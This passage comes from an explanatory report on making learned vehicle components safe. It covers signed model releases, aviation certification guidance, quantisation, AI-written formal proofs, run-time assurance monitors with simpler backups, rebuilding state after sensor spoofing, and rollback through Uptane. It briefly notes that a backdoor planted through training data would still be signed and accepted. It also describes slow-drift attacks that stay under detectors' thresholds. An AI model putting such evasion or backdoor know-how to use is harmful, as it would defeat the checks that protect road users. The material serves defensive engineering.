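| Download | The car receives a genuine model meant for German roads | The car compares its own type with the one in the manifest |
| Car's storage | Someone with access to the car overwrites the model | The application checks the model again at the next start |

Checking only the download would miss the first three substitutions, because the release system would sign whatever file reached it. The second server helps only if the conversion gives an identical file every time. Some converters can give different files from the same model, because they time several ways of doing each calculation and keep the fastest, which may change between runs. In that case the company has to compare how the two converted models behave.

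An older release of the model would pass every check in the table, so the car needs separate protection against old versions. A thief who could use the release key would be more dangerous, because the car would accept any model the thief signed. The company can require two people to approve each signature, and it needs a way to make cars stop accepting a stolen key.

### Why a valid signature gives no protection against a flawed model

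The training data for 0f6b included the mislabelled 20 mph sign. The file still passes every check in the table, because nobody substituted anything.

The only information about the file in the signature formula is its hash, which doesn't indicate whether the model reads signs correctly. A model that misreads every partly hidden sign gets a signature just as valid as a perfect model's. A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the release key approved this exact file. If an attacker planted a backdoor through the training data, the maker will sign the model with the backdoor in it, and every car in the fleet will accept it.

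Signatures still matter for correctness because they help show that the car runs the file the testers examined, so the test results apply to it. If they tested file 0f6b but the car might be running another file, even excellent results provide little evidence about the car.

### The code around the model and the tools that trained it

A sign detector needs ordinary software as well as a model. One program crops and scales the camera image, another runs the network, and a third turns the output into a message for the rest of the car. Engineers wrote this code, so they can trace it to requirements and test it in the usual way. For aircraft, EASA expects existing software guidance to cover most of this work, with additions for problems such as memory management.

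Faults in this code can be hard to notice from the system's output. Suppose the network was trained on images with colour channels in the order red, green, blue, but the car's camera delivers them as blue, green, red. The software would not crash, and the model may still recognise many signs by their shapes, although the red border of a speed-limit sign would be blue in its input. An ordinary test that compares one processed image with the expected values would find this fault, but testing only the model would miss it.

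There is a bigger gap in the guidance for hardware. EASA considers existing guidance adequate for several established kinds of chip, but not for graphics processors and other AI accelerators. These can process tasks in an unpredictable order, and the tasks can interfere with one another in complex ways.

Engineers also have to decide how far to trust their tools. In aviation, if they rely on a tool's output without checking it, they must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its purpose. They usually do not have to qualify a compiler, because they test the program it produces, but they do have to qualify a tool that replaces a manual check.

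EASA's objective LM-03 applies this idea to training. Developers have to document what credit they want from the training environment, meaning which parts of their argument depend on it working properly, and qualify it to match. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to depend on it as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. This makes sense because a training environment can include large software frameworks, drivers and a cluster of processors, all of which change often. If a bug in the framework makes the network learn badly, tests of the finished model have a good chance of showing it.

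Engineers then have to qualify the test tools instead. If the program that scores the tests counts missed signs as detected, the results will be wrong. But a scoring program can be a few hundred lines long, so it is much easier to qualify than a training framework.

The FAA puts even more weight on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned about the draft joint standard's emphasis on development processes. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Applicants must then show that the deployed system meets those requirements, which they can't do by documenting the training process alone.

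EASA asks the buyer of a finished model to check that it suits the new task and operating conditions, and to deactivate any functions the system will not use. If the seller's documents cannot show that the training met EASA's objectives, the buyer has to meet them some other way. The buyer also has to build a test set, even though it did none of the training.

### Does the installed model behave like the trained one?

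To convert a trained model, engineers remove the parts needed only for training, fix the weights as constants, and translate the file into a format the onboard computer can use. They may also shrink the model by pruning, which removes weights or neurons, or by quantisation, which stores the numbers less precisely.

For shrinking of this kind, Objective LM-06 requires developers to document any optimisation after training that may affect the model's behaviour, and to assess its effect. EASA wants this done during training and validation, so that final verification is carried out on the smaller model. Objectives IMP-04 and IMP-06 to IMP-08 cover the later conversion steps, which are not supposed to change the model's behaviour.

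Engineers measure the effect of quantisation rather than assume it is harmless. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and an engineer cuts each one from 32 bits to 8. Eight bits allow 256 values, so neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart, and rounding changes a weight by at most 0.0039. Now take a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1. If the rounding errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.07. If every error is at its maximum and in the same direction, the total is off by 3.9. This worst case is very unlikely, but it is difficult to rule out for every neuron and every input.

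Even a conversion that keeps all 32 bits can change the output, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because there is no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Differences this large are rare in practice, but a network performs millions of additions, and two chips may do them in different orders.

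EASA asks developers to set tolerances in advance for how far the installed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. They then run the installed model on the test set and explain any difference in performance. They also analyse differences between the platforms the two models run on, such as different mathematical libraries, unless they have repeated the complete verification on the onboard hardware.

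This comparison needs to cover individual outputs as well as the overall score. Suppose a trained sign detector gets 9,560 of 10,000 test images right, and the converted one gets 9,550. The score has fallen by only 0.1 percentage points, but the conversion might have corrected errors on 50 images and introduced errors on 60 others. If most of the 60 are stop signs in heavy rain, the converted model has a new weakness in a dangerous situation, which comparing the outputs image by image would reveal.

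Engineers also have to test the model in the system where it will run. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can verify that the installed model matches the trained one only after the individual software and hardware items have been put together. EASA wants two test environments, one with the model and its supporting code on the target computer, and one with that computer connected to the other parts of its subsystem, including the sensors. If the maker later changes the chip, it has to work out which checks to repeat, because the earlier approval does not automatically cover the new chip.

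The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls for performance evidence during development, for the finished trained model, and for its executable version. It does not specify how much evidence is sufficient at each assurance level.

### What machine-checked proofs now cover

Tests show that a program worked on the inputs someone tried, while a formal proof can cover every input. Engineers describe the program and the required property in a mathematical language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

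Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, for which researchers proved that the code matches its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

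AI has reduced the work needed for formal verification. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed huge numbers of semi-random inputs into one entry point of a library and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into statements about every possible input and then proved them.

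EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of 239 entry points, the compiled test program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). Testing could not cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. The work took a few weeks.

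Some of the proofs apply to code that Claude first had to repair. OpenNET reports that the project found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including the one in libexpat. It also reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines.

Nobody could read that much, but it isn't necessary. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People can concentrate on the checker and the statement it checked. In aviation, a supplement to DO-178C has let developers replace some tests with proofs since 2011, so a route to approval exists. A maker that relied on the checker this way would have to show that the checker is dependable, as with any other tool that replaces a manual check.

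The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is a little unfair, because "never crashes" is a much weaker property than "does what the specification describes". An image library that decoded every picture as solid black would never crash, but a sign detector that used it would miss every sign. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. A proof built from a crash test can miss these bugs for the same reason.

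The proofs also apply only to the modelled computer. A car maker that compiled the same library for a different processor would have a different program and would need a new proof. It would also need a new proof if several threads used the library at once.

Some recent proofs cover stronger properties. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the format's published specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging service Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code for a common type of ARM processor.

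The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust without proof. The 26,000 lines contain the specifications and the description of the processor. A safety assessor could realistically read them, since at 100 lines an hour this would take 260 hours, or six or seven working weeks.

Verifying machine code also removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a reason for another recent proof, which covers a whole Linux program, including its copy of the standard C library, for the x86 processors common in desktop computers.

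Writing the right specification is now the harder part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI model translate a software toolkit into formal languages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this good news, but say that finding bugs doesn't establish that the code is correct. A proof covers only its own model of the program and its specification, and the checker will accept the proof even if either is wrong. For example, an emergency-braking program could provably match a specification that gives the wrong stopping distance on ice.

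### How far proofs reach into neural networks

The proofs described so far are about code that people wrote. They can show that the program running a neural network won't crash, but not that the network gives good answers. Engineers need a proof about the network's weights to show that.

Many networks use a simple rule called ReLU, in which a neuron outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to simple linear arithmetic. A proof can go through the cases. Take a tiny network with two such neurons:

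$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

If *x* is negative, both neurons are off and *y* is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and *y* equals *x*. Above 1, both are on and *y* is 1. So *y* stays between 0 and 1 for every input. Calculating with ranges, the quicker method that engineers use on small aviation networks, gives much looser bounds. For *x* between 0 and 3, the first neuron lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so the method shows only that *y* is between −2 and 3.

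Going through cases is difficult because there are so many of them. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used the tool Reluplex to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. One property limited the score that a network could give to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. In principle, 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex succeeded because it could rule out most patterns without checking each one. This gets harder as networks grow, which is why the practical limit is a few thousand neurons.

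Proofs can cover much larger networks, including image networks with millions of weights, if the property being proved is narrower. The usual one is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular photograph changes slightly. Most neurons stay on or stay off under such small changes. If only 20 neurons out of 100,000 can switch, there are about a million cases to check, which a computer can manage.

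Local proofs cover a huge number of images but leave out most of the changes that matter on a road. If each pixel in a 100-by-100 greyscale photograph of a road sign can get up to two shades lighter or darker, there are about 10^6,990 possible images, and one proof covers them all. But it doesn't cover the image if the sun comes out and every pixel gets ten shades lighter, or if a branch hangs across the sign. Engineers can write a separate property for a uniform change in brightness because a single number describes it, but nobody has a similar formula for every possible branch.

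Each proof also covers only one photograph. A developer can repeat it for 10,000 test images and report the share that pass, but those images are still a sample, so the result supports a statistical claim about new images, with the same margin of error as an ordinary test of that size. EASA's concept paper calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but says they seem limited to local evaluations. This limit applies to image networks but not to the small collision-avoidance networks.

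Conversion can also invalidate a proof. Many tools treat weights as exact numbers and ignore the rounding that a computer does after each step. If a proof shows that the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, rounding could change the model's answer. A proof about the trained model also doesn't automatically apply to a version with 8-bit weights. Engineers can avoid both problems by proving the property for the installed version, with its actual arithmetic, but this usually makes the calculation harder.

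When a proof fails, the same tools can search for an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. EASA suggests adding such inputs to the training data and retraining. After any retraining, the developer has to repeat the tests, proofs and conversion checks before signing the new model.

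## How does a system stay safe in the seconds after a fault?

Neither tests nor proofs can rule out a wrong answer from a large image network, so engineers also plan how the system will respond to one. This fallback has to start before anyone knows the cause of the fault, and it may have to work while some sensors are giving false readings.

### A monitor and a simpler controller

The usual arrangement is run-time assurance. A monitor checks the main controller during operation and switches to a simpler, verified backup before the system crosses a safety limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the idea under the name Simplex.

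The main controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor and backup work the same way in each case. Engineers can therefore change the main controller without verifying the monitor and backup again, which is a big advantage if developers keep retraining a model. Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the main controller is safe, and see run-time assurance as an addition to that evidence.

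The backup can have a narrower job than the main controller. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it needs only a simple, verified way to keep the system safe or make it safe again. A learned driver might plan a route across a city while its backup can only brake. A second copy of the learned driver would be a poor backup, because both copies would contain the same faults. *GURU* (2026) notes that in nuclear plants, the main worry about several digital units failing together is that identical copies share software faults, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

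The monitor has to act early. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no backup can save it. If a car has speed *v*, can brake at *a*, and needs a time *τ* before the brakes act, its distance *d* from an obstacle must satisfy

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², needs 46 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch to braking at least that far before the obstacle. If a wet road halves the braking, the distance rises to 86 metres. The car will often brake needlessly if engineers assume a wet road everywhere, and too late in the rain if they assume a dry one.

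A monitor can check more than the distance to an obstacle. The safety-argument templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor into three guards, which cover the environment, the component's health and the component's behaviour. In a car, these might respond to fog that puts the car outside its operational design domain, a camera that has stopped sending images, and a steering command that would take the car off the road.

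### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies run-time assurance to the F-16 fighter, with the pilot as the main controller. The first aircraft received it in autumn 2014.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning sounded and the instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times, but the student could not respond. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its earlier rate of descent, it would have fallen that distance in about three seconds.

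The backup manoeuvre is very simple. It does not depend on why the pilot stopped flying, and it would be the same if a neural network had put the aircraft into the dive. But the rescue does not show how often the system fails, and the aircraft carried no learned model. A ground-collision monitor also needs the aircraft's position. If it took that from a spoofed GPS receiver, it could miss a real mountain or pull up to avoid one that is not there. Some airliners' terrain warning systems have given crews the same false instruction to pull up.

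### Where can a driverless car stop?

A car's backup can aim for a state in which little more can go wrong. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of parking on the shoulder. If the shoulder lies between 9 and 10 metres from a reference line, the car reaches its target when its sideways position is in that range and its speed is zero.

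Reaching a safe place to stop is harder than braking. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and slowing gently at 3 m/s² needs ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. Throughout that time it must be able to steer, track its position in the lane and find a gap in the traffic. If the fault has removed any of these abilities, the car may have to stop in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it from behind.

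Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, used simulation to test a braking backup for a learned driver. The backup uses lidar and a conventional algorithm that is certain to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. The car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain, which sets its maximum safe speed.

The researchers made the learned driver fail to react to a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. The car crashed in all ten runs without the backup and in none with it. However, the car never finished its route with the backup, because it stopped in front of the obstacle and the run ended there.

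The simplest backup treated everything in view as a threat, so an obstacle in the next lane made it stop the car unnecessarily. A newer version used the learned driver's lane detection to determine that the obstacle was in another lane, and only released the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane detection this way preserves the original guarantee if it does not feed into the learned driver's obstacle detection. However, they assume that the lane detection is correct. If it wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the backup may not brake when it should.

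The guarantee also assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not apply when mud covers a lidar or a child runs into the road.

### When stopping is dangerous

An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its backup must be able to fly it to a runway. A small drone can land almost anywhere, but *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) warns that an automatic landing may put it down in a hazardous place or let an attacker capture it.

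Some industrial processes have no safe stop either. *RISK* (Abbas, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a chemical reactor that gives off toxic gas, which a scrubber neutralises. If the reactor overheats, the operator adds coolant and vents gas to the scrubber. But if an attacker has already pushed the reactor close to its limits, the scrubber may not handle the extra gas, and continuing to vent could release some of it untreated. In another of the paper's examples, a robot that stops abruptly may drop the part it is carrying.

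Even a correct response can come too late. In a simulated water plant, an alarm sounds when a tank's level reaches 90 units, and the tank overflows at 100. An attacker opens the inflow and blocks the drain, and the level is already 96 when the operator's response begins. The inlet valve takes three seconds to close while the level rises by about 1.5 units per second, so the level reaches 100.5 and the tank overflows. To prevent this, the response would have had to begin at 95.5 or below.

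Abbas and colleagues ran 517 attack scenarios on software replicas of the conventional controllers in a small factory, a chemical plant and a water plant. Although the attacker lost access as soon as the alarm went off, the recovery procedure failed in 392 scenarios. In 222 of them it could not finish in time or reach its goal, and in 170 it caused a new hazard. In the failed cases, the median time left when the alarm went off was 5 seconds in the factory, 18 in the chemical plant and 7 in the water plant.

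The researchers' tool searched specifically for this weakness, so 392 out of 517 is not the rate to expect in real attacks. Only 7% to 8% of the scenarios from two other attack generators had the same result. Better detection alone did not solve the problem. When the researchers repeated the 392 failed scenarios with two advanced detectors, the alarm came early enough in only 28% of them with one detector and 20% with the other.

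The researchers also analysed a steam boiler at a working fertilizer plant, without touching the live equipment. In a simulated attack, the normal recovery procedure could not stop the water level from falling, so a separate protection system shut the boiler down. This prevented further damage but interrupted production. The plant's engineers confirmed the weakness and changed their guidance so that operators would step in earlier.

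### Rebuilding the state from saved data

A backup that has to keep a vehicle moving needs the vehicle's position and speed, which restarting the software does not by itself provide. *REPOSE* (2026) simulates an attack on a control system and concludes that the system stays unsafe unless the recovery also re-creates its state.

State recovery rebuilds this information from data the system saved before the fault:

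1. In normal operation, the system regularly saves its estimated state and every control command.
2. When a detector reports false sensor data, the system discards the states it recorded since the corruption may have begun.
3. It takes the newest remaining state and uses the saved commands to calculate what must have happened since.
4. It continues from there with each new command until the sensor recovers or the estimate becomes too uncertain.

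The third step uses a model of how the system moves:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k)$$

Here *x*(*k*) is the state at sample *k* and *u*(*k*) is the command. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, and *B* describes the effect of the command. For a car on a straight road with ten samples a second, the state could be its position *p* and speed *v*, and the command its acceleration *u*:

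$$\begin{pmatrix} p \\ v \end{pmatrix}_{k+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} p \\ v \end{pmatrix}_{k} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.005 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} u_k$$

The first row adds a tenth of a second of travel to the position, and the second row updates the speed.

Suppose the system takes ten samples a second, the alarm comes at sample 50, and the detector can take half a second to flag a false reading. Samples 46 to 50 are then suspect. Sample 45 is also suspect because it is exactly half a second old, and the corruption could have begun just as the system took it. The system therefore starts its calculation from sample 44, when the car was at 100 metres and travelling at 20 metres per second. If the saved commands show steady braking at 2 m/s², six steps of the calculation put the car at 111.64 metres, travelling at 18.8 metres per second.

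The saved data must therefore go back further than the longest detection delay. A system that kept only the last five samples would have no trustworthy state to start from.

The method in *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) finds the newest checkpoint older than the longest detection delay of any part of the system. All the values in a checkpoint must come from the same moment, since a position from one second and a speed from another could describe a motion that never happened.

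### How long does a rebuilt state stay accurate?

The calculation cannot account for wind, hills or worn brakes, so its errors grow. If the real acceleration differs from the model's by 0.2 m/s², then after two seconds the position is wrong by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 2^2 = 0.4\ \text{metres}$$

After ten seconds, the time needed for the gentle stop on the shoulder, the error would be 10 metres. That might not matter along a straight shoulder, but an error of even one metre sideways could leave the car in traffic. The car therefore still needs a working sensor that can find the edge of the road.

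Sridhar and colleagues calculate in advance how long a fault can last before the error passes an acceptable limit. If it lasts longer, the system makes a safe stop. With an acceleration error of 0.2 m/s² and a limit of one metre, the estimate is usable for about 3.2 seconds. That time runs from the checkpoint, so an older checkpoint leaves less time after the alarm. Saving checkpoints more often can leave more time but takes more memory.

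They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that followed a circle with a two-metre radius and saved a checkpoint every second. They twice shifted its position readings by five metres in each direction. A standard estimator followed the false readings. The detector raised the alarm after a quarter of a second, and from then on the rebuilt position stayed close to the true one.

State recovery also falls short for learned perception because the equations predict the vehicle's own movement, but not whether a pedestrian has stepped into the road since the camera failed.

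### Tests on drones and rovers

Dash and colleagues tested a system called DeLorean on real vehicles with conventional controllers. After an alarm, DeLorean identifies which sensors are giving false readings. It rebuilds only the values that depend on those sensors and keeps using the other sensors.

The researchers used three real drones, a real ground rover, and a simulated drone and rover. They had no equipment for physical attacks, so they altered the sensor readings in software, for example by shifting the GPS position by 5 to 50 metres. The attacks affected up to five types of sensor at once. A mission counted as a success if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination.

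DeLorean succeeded in 93% of cases overall. The table compares it in simulation with an earlier method that ignores all sensors after an alarm.

| Types of sensor attacked | Success with DeLorean | Success when ignoring all sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 3 | 100% | 84% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% |

The advantage disappears when all five sensor types are attacked, because DeLorean then has no good sensor left. The real vehicles had similar results. They succeeded every time with up to three types attacked and 80% of the time with five, and none crashed.

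Using the good sensors also made recovery smoother. In one test of the earlier method, a real drone meant to climb to 10 metres climbed to 18, because it had no measurement it could use to detect that it had reached its target. In a similar test with DeLorean, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its planned path.

DeLorean used 5.5% to 9.2% of the real vehicles' processor time and about half a megabyte of memory. Attacks increased battery use by 14% to 22%, mainly because of extra manoeuvres and longer missions. This overhead is modest, but the test was easier than real conditions because the researchers assumed there were no obstacles in the way. A car 10 metres from where it should be could hit a building.

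Later work has used learned controllers for recovery. *SpecGuard* (2024), a follow-up to DeLorean, trained one to follow the mission's rules during an attack. In simulation it succeeded twice as often as five earlier methods, though it used more processor time than DeLorean, at 13.6% to 15.3%. *ARMOR* (2025) reports a learned drone controller that completed 88% of missions on average under five kinds of attack, without a crash. A standard learned controller crashed when its GPS was spoofed. But learned recovery controllers are also hard to verify, so they cannot simply replace the verified backup in run-time assurance.

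*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) presents a method for finding a system's true state when its sensors conflict, which can work even when more than half of them give false readings. Suppose three of five sensors give false readings, and each sensor's readings over several steps are enough to calculate the whole state. The method calculates the state from each sensor separately and looks for answers that match. The two good sensors give the same answer, while the false ones usually disagree.

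The method fails if the three false sensors all indicate the same wrong state, which Liu considers very hard for an attacker to arrange. It also assumes that the same sensors stay false throughout and that the good sensors have no random error, though no real vehicle's sensors are completely free of it.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents a method that finds every past state that could explain the last few sensor readings, rather than choosing one, then uses the saved commands to project each state forward. Finding all these states can take a lot of computation, which is a problem when the vehicle has only a fraction of a second to respond.

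### How slow corruption gets into the saved data

These checkpoints are trustworthy only if the detector works. The system saves a state as good because no alarm has sounded, so if a false signal drifts too slowly to set off the alarm, the system will save corrupted states as good.

Many detectors add up small discrepancies over time, so they can catch a steady error too small to notice in any one sample. When Dash and colleagues gave every sensor a steady false reading, the detector responded in less than 3.3 seconds. When only GPS was false, it took up to about 15 to 18 seconds. They therefore divided the saved data into windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. After an alarm, DeLorean discards the current window and starts from the newest state in the previous one.

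A window longer than the detection delay is not enough if the attack begins in one window and the alarm comes in the next. This happened in a test on the simulated drone, which had 15.5-second windows. A gradually growing error began at 10 seconds, and the detector raised the alarm at 25 seconds. The 15-second delay was slightly shorter than a window, but the first window had already ended with more than five seconds of corrupted data in it.

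The attack moved the drone 3.28 metres off its path, and an intermittent attack moved it 2.1 metres. DeLorean recovered from both, and Dash and colleagues call the effect on the saved data negligible. That judgement is reasonable for a drone with a 10-metre tolerance, but 3.28 metres is almost the width of a motorway lane.

Counting back from the alarm would have avoided the corrupted data, because the system would have ignored the last 15.5 seconds and started from a clean state at 9.5 seconds. But it would then have had to calculate 15.5 seconds of movement, and an acceleration error of 0.2 m/s² would have put the position wrong by 24 metres if no other sensor could correct it. With a slow detector, engineers therefore have to choose between a recent state that may be corrupted and an old one that is no longer accurate.

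Even a very long window does not help if the detector never responds. Lu and colleagues, who surveyed 30 papers on recovery, mention research on attacks that detectors can never catch. If a false position drifts by 1 centimetre per second and the alarm sounds only when the error reaches 5 metres, the alarm takes more than eight minutes to sound. By then, every state in an 18.5-second window is wrong by at least 4.8 metres, although the states agree closely with one another.

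An independent measurement can correct such an error without relying on the saved data. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulated drone swarms in which a false satellite signal shifted the drones' measured positions by up to 1 centimetre per second for 400 seconds, enough to put them 4 metres off. At every drift rate, the average error stayed at about 0.45 metres for drones that had another source of position and 0.56 metres for the rest, which measured their distances to other drones in the swarm.

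## What has to be kept to put an earlier version back, and how is that done safely?

After a fallback has stopped a car or landed a drone, the faulty version is still installed. The quickest repair is often a rollback, which replaces it with an earlier version that worked. This is possible only if the maker kept that version and everything it needs to run.

### What each saved item is for

Suppose version 7 of a sign detector misreads signs and the maker wants to return to version 6. The maker then needs most of the following:

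| Item to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Software image and model weights of the last good version | Reinstalling it |
| Settings, calibration and maps that match that version | Making it behave as it did in testing |
| Hashes, signed manifest and test results | Confirming that the stored copy is the approved one |
| List of what each car has installed | Finding the affected cars and checking that the rollback reached them |
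| Dataset versions, provenance records and training code | Finding bad data and retraining without it |
| Training checkpoints | Restarting training from a point before the bad data entered |
| Recorder data and the faulty version itself | Reproducing the failure and finding its cause |

Machine-learning teams already have tools for keeping some of what is needed to restore an earlier version. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes versioned datasets, experiment logs and a model registry as crucial for traceability in aircraft certification.

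Matching settings are easy to forget. A camera system can estimate the distance to a sign as

$$d = \frac{fH}{h}$$

where *H* is the sign's real height, *h* is its height in the image in pixels, and *f* is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. Suppose version 6 works on reduced images, for which *f* is 1,200, and version 7 works on sharper ones, for which *f* is 1,600. A sign 0.75 metres tall that appears 30 pixels tall to version 6 is 30 metres away. If the rollback restores the model but leaves version 7's setting in place, the car will calculate 40 metres and may brake too late.

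The maker can avoid this by storing and reinstalling the whole approved configuration together. Uptane, an open framework for updating vehicle software, allows a single image to contain program code, data (such as engine parameters and maps), or both.

Engineers should copy the recorder data before the rollback, because reinstalling software may overwrite it. Uncompressed colour video at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 30 frames a second takes up about 11 gigabytes a minute, so a recorder might overwrite old footage continuously and save only the last minute when a fallback starts. Compression saves space but changes the pixels, so the model may respond differently.

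Engineers who have kept the original images can run versions 6 and 7 on the same scene. If version 7 misses a sign that version 6 finds, a rollback to version 6 will probably help. If both miss it, the fault is older than version 7 and the rollback will not remove it.

### Two partitions and a recovery image

The main US guideline on restoring firmware, the low-level software a device needs to start and run, is SP 800-193, which NIST published in 2018. The draft version, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), gives three principles: protection keeps firmware and critical data intact, detection finds corruption, and recovery restores both to an intact state. NIST wrote the guideline for personal computers, servers and network devices, but expects it to apply broadly to other systems.

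A device can follow some of the principles but not others. AMI, a firmware company, explains that the guideline calls a device "protected" if it resists unauthorised changes, "recoverable" if it can detect and repair corruption, and "resilient" if it does all of these.

A car can apply the three principles with two storage partitions, A and B, and a separate recovery image:

1. **Write.** The car runs version 6 from partition A and writes version 7 to partition B. If the download fails halfway, version 6 is unaffected.
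2. **Check.** The car confirms that the new file is complete, has a valid signature and is newer than the installed version.
3. **Trial start.** Once parked, the car restarts from partition B. The startup program allows version 7 a limited number of attempts, such as three.
4. **Self-test.** Version 7 tests its sensors, runs the model on a few stored images and compares the answers with the expected ones. If everything passes, the car uses partition B from then on.
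5. **Return.** If version 7 crashes or fails the self-test three times, the startup program goes back to partition A.
6. **Recovery.** If neither partition contains a valid version, the startup program loads the recovery image.

The *White Paper* from Winbond, a memory chip maker, describes a similar order for the first steps. The chip swaps the old and new images only after the new one has passed every check, so a failure during the update still leaves the device with working software.

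The recovery image can be much smaller than the normal software. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* suggests a limited version that can do little except start an update, and recommends allowing only authorised people to trigger it. A car's recovery image would not need to be able to drive the car. The device must store the recovery image separately from the main one, so that a fault in one does not damage the other.

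The recovery route needs the same signature checks as a normal update. Otherwise, an attacker could damage both partitions to force the car to use weaker checks. *Signed Recovery* describes how EDK II, a widely used firmware project, verifies a recovery package before using it.

Automatic return works only for faults that appear within minutes. A model that misreads partly hidden signs will start normally and pass a short self-test. By the time the maker learns of the problem, the car may have installed another update over version 6, since two partitions hold only one previous version. In that case, the maker has to send version 6 again from its own archive.

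### Reissuing version 6 as version 8

Devices reject versions with lower numbers than the one installed, because old releases still have valid signatures and some have security flaws that attackers know about. The same rule stops the maker from reinstalling version 6 over version 7.

Uptane uses two servers to get around this while still keeping attackers out. The Image repository holds the approved files and their descriptions, which the maker signs with keys kept offline. Each description includes the file's hash and can include a release counter. The Director repository is online and specifies which files each car should install.

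The car accepts a file only if both servers give the same hash and counter, and the counter is not lower than the installed version's. The descriptions also have their own version numbers, so an attacker cannot simply resend an old one. An attacker who takes over the Director can ask a car to install version 6, but cannot raise that version's counter without the offline keys.

To reinstall version 6, the maker takes these steps:

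1. Engineers retrieve the file from the archive and check its hash.
2. They write a new description that gives the same file a release counter of 8, and authorised staff sign it with the offline keys.
3. Testers install it on a few reserved vehicles that currently run version 7.
4. The Director tells the affected cars to install it.
5. Each car reports what it now has installed, and the maker compares the reports with its list.

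The table shows how a car would respond before and after this rollback.

| Installed version | File offered | Release counter | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
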